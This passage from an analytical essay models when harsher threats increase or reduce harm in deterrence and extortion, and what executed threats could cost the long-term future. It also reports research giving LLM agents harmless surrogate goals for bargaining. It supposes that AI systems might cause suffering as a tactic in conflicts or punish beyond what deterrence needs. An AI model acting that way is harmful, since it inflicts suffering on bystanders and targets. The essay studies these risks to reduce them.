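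A heavier penalty may also fail to deter because the enforcer checks less often. In the model of *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), an enforcer has to check whether anyone has broken a rule. If breaking it brings a gain of 20 and the penalty is 100, checking 20 per cent of the time is enough to deter. If the penalty rises to 1,000, 2 per cent is enough. An enforcer that hasn't committed itself to a level of checking then checks less, so a violator still faces an expected punishment of 20 and violations need not fall. A heavier penalty reduces violations in this model only if the enforcer commits itself to keep gathering information.

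### When the demand grows with the threat

So far, the target's gain from defiance has not depended on the size of the threat. But an extortionist who can do more damage can demand more, and a larger demand makes refusing more attractive.

Suppose that a target's loss if harmed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100s, where s measures how severe the threat is. The target knows its loss, but the threatener doesn't. The threatener demands D and has bound itself to carry out the threat if the target refuses, which costs it nothing. The target pays if its loss would be greater than D, so the threatener collects on average

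D(1 − D/100s).

This is largest when D = 50s. Half of all targets have less than that to lose, so half refuse, whatever the value of s. Their losses range from 0 to 50s and average 25s, which makes the expected harm per target

½ × 25s = 12.5s.

A threat that is ten times as severe is just as likely to be carried out, and does ten times as much harm when it is. The target has no reason to be more cautious, because it would also have to give up ten times as much to be safe.

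The expected harm also depends on what it costs to carry out the threat and on how widely targets' losses vary. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener 20s, it demands only 40s, 40 per cent of targets refuse, and the expected harm falls to 8s. If every target's loss lies between 50s and 100s, the threatener's best demand is 50s, everyone pays and nobody is harmed at any level of severity. As in Fearon's model of the challenger and the deterrer, uncertainty leads to harm only if it is large enough.

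Better information about targets also reduces the expected harm. Suppose the threatener can tell whether a target's loss is above or below 50s. It demands 50s from those with more to lose, who all pay, and 25s from the others, half of whom refuse. The expected harm falls by three-quarters to about 3.1s, while the threatener's income rises by a quarter.

The most important assumption is that the target can always pay. If no target can hand over more than 100, the threatener's best demand reaches this limit when s is 2, and the expected harm is then 25. As the threat becomes more severe, the demand stays at 100 and fewer targets refuse, so the expected harm falls to 5 when s is 10 and to 0.5 when s is 100. Once the threatener demands everything the target has, increasing the severity has much the same effect as when the forbidden act is fixed. This turning point comes at a higher s for wealthier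 targets. In this example, the highest expected harm is always a quarter of what the target can pay.

Ransomware offers a partial parallel. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, treat the criminal as a monopolist selling victims access to their own files. They asked 149 people at a British university, most of them students, alumni or local residents, how much they valued their files. From the answers, they estimated that ransomware as criminals then used it cost each victim about £150. If criminals chose the most profitable ransom, the loss would rise to about £250 and the criminals' profits would roughly double. These losses include both ransoms and lost files, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from executed threats. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also make clear that the survey was small and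 not representative.

An earlier version of the paper, *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), adds that criminals would do even better by charging different victims different amounts, but the survey suggests this would be difficult. Women were willing to pay £326 on average and men £233, and age was only weakly related to what people would pay.

### Severity in four situations

The table compares these two calculations with two earlier ones. When a deterrer sees only a noisy signal of what the target did, it can punish less often as punishments become harsher, and the expected harm stays the same. When two agents might both commit to demanding 70 out of 100, a more harmful clash makes each less willing to insist on 70. For extortion, severity means the average loss that targets face. The last column leaves out the loss of the 100 that the agents were sharing.

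| Severity | Fixed act, certain punishment | Noisy observation | Extortion with no limit on payment | Clash of commitments, per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Too weak to deter | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 250 | 0.4 |

All four columns are illustrations, and their assumptions matter more than the exact figures. Expected harm disappears in the first column because no target's gain exceeds 100 and nobody makes a mistake. In the last column, the agents are in equilibrium, but if one in ten were overconfident, as in the earlier example, expected harm at a severity of 1,000 would be 10 per side instead of 0.4.

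A worse threat can therefore increase suffering, or it can deter defiance so well that it does not. The outcome depends on whether the temptation to defy grows along with the threat, and on how often agents defy threats by mistake.

### Why a small share of resources could matter so much

Executed threats might do great damage even if they consumed only a small part of an advanced civilisation's resources. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how good the future could be if groups with different moral views traded with each other. They see trade as a reason for optimism, partly because very capable AI advisers could find deals and write contracts that everyone could rely on. But they think threats could undo much of the benefit.

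In one example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer, although they were not a party to the dispute. The harm to Bob is what matters to the bargaining, and it may be very different from the amount the animals suffer. If Bob cared only a tenth as much about each animal, Alice would have to threaten ten times as many to put the same pressure on him.

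Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources. Suppose the other 99 per cent produce as much good as they can, and the threats are equally effective at producing bad. If goods and bads count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 per cent of its potential. If bads count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1 per cent, which is worse than nothing.

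More generally, if bads count w times as much as goods, executed threats cancel all the value of the future when their share of resources reaches 1/(1 + w).

| Weight of bads compared with goods | Value of the future if threats use 1% of resources | Share of resources that would cancel all value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | −1% | 1% |

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the weight at between 4 and 10, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. With these weights, threats that use 1 per cent of resources remove between 5 and 11 per cent of the value of an otherwise ideal future.

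The loss is proportionally greater if the rest of the future is far from ideal. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that the future will achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value on average if humanity survives. If 99 per cent of resources were used only a tenth as well as they could be, they would produce 9.9 per cent of the potential value. With a weight of 10, executed threats that used the remaining 1 per cent would cancel all of that value. This assumes that threateners produce bads far more efficiently than everyone else produces goods, which is conceivable because threateners pick what their targets most want to avoid, while most people aren't trying to maximise moral value.

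Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction to the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, describes views on which no amount of good can make up for certain kinds of intense suffering. On these views, the number and severity of executed threats matter far more than what happens to the other 99 per cent of resources. Classical utilitarianism, by contrast, allows enough happiness to outweigh suffering.

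Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that bads can outweigh goods even if suffering gets no special weight. On some views, there is a limit to the total value of good things but not to how bad things can get. If we add up goods and bads separately, a large enough civilisation reaches the limit on goods, while each further executed threat still makes things worse. It may also take fewer resources to create something very bad than something equally good.

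They conclude that most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats. An exception is a view that sets an upper limit on value, adds goods and bads together before applying the limit, and does not weigh bads very heavily. On such a view, a large surplus of goods could absorb the damage from a small share of executed threats.

Threats that nobody carries out can also do harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the best moral views may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if they always paid. In the earlier calculation, half of targets pay 50s, so the average payment is 25s, twice the expected harm. A payment in itself only transfers money to the threatener, but it leads to more suffering if Bob would have used the money to prevent suffering and Alice uses it for something worthless.

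### Reasons to expect less harm

The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and the true share might be far smaller. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little has been published, partly because writing about them could give people ideas. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think that suffering on an enormous scale is very unlikely: there is no direct evidence that it will happen, and most intelligent agents would rather use their resources for something else. He still thinks AI systems might cause suffering as a tactic in conflicts, even if none of them wanted it for its own sake.

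Laws might prevent many threats. Most legal systems already ban blackmail and threats of violence, and an advanced civilisation could enforce such laws much more reliably. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. A man may lawfully ask a woman for money by saying he will be sad without it, even if the thought of his sadness distresses her. They think it could be very hard to draw an objective line between requests like this and threats that destroy value. Groups with different values might also fail to agree on a legal system that bans such threats, or the system might not last.

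Agents might also redirect threats toward a harmless surrogate goal. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents such a goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The agents were meant to care as much about a threatener burning money as about the threatener spending the same amount to hurt their owner.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether the model responded to both in the same way. Explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked much less well than training it on examples. Another successful method had three steps. The model first decided whether someone was threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with the ordinary threat instead, then responded to the new version without seeing the original,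 so it couldn't refuse merely because it knew the threat was harmless. This method also had the fewest unwanted effects on the model's behavior elsewhere.

These results suggest that designers can give an AI agent a surrogate goal without changing it much. They don't show that threateners would believe in the new goal or choose the harmless threat. If half of threateners switched, the expected harm from extortion in the earlier calculation would fall from 12.5s to 6.25s, but targets would still pay 25s on average.

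Finally, an efficient deterrer has no reason to inflict more harm than deterrence requires, and may have good reason not to make a weak threat at all. In the example with a fixed act, suppose that the deterrer loses 20 from each violation, and that punishing a target harms the deterrer as much as the target. Without a threat, every target commits the act and the deterrer loses 20 each time. If it threatens a harm of 50, half of targets defy it and it loses 70 on each of them, for an average loss of 35. Threatening is therefore worthwhile only if it can inflict more than 80. The expected harm is then below 16, compared with a peak of 25 if it also made weaker threats, and falls to zero if it can inflict 100, because every target then complies.

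An extortionist has less reason for restraint, because a worse threat lets it demand more until the target has nothing left to give. Some agents might also want to punish more than deterrence requires. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly think those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them, and that AI systems might learn this attitude from human writing. A deterrer with this attitude might inflict 10,000 units of suffering on a target that defied it by mistake, even though a threat of 100 would have deterred everyone who could be deterred.
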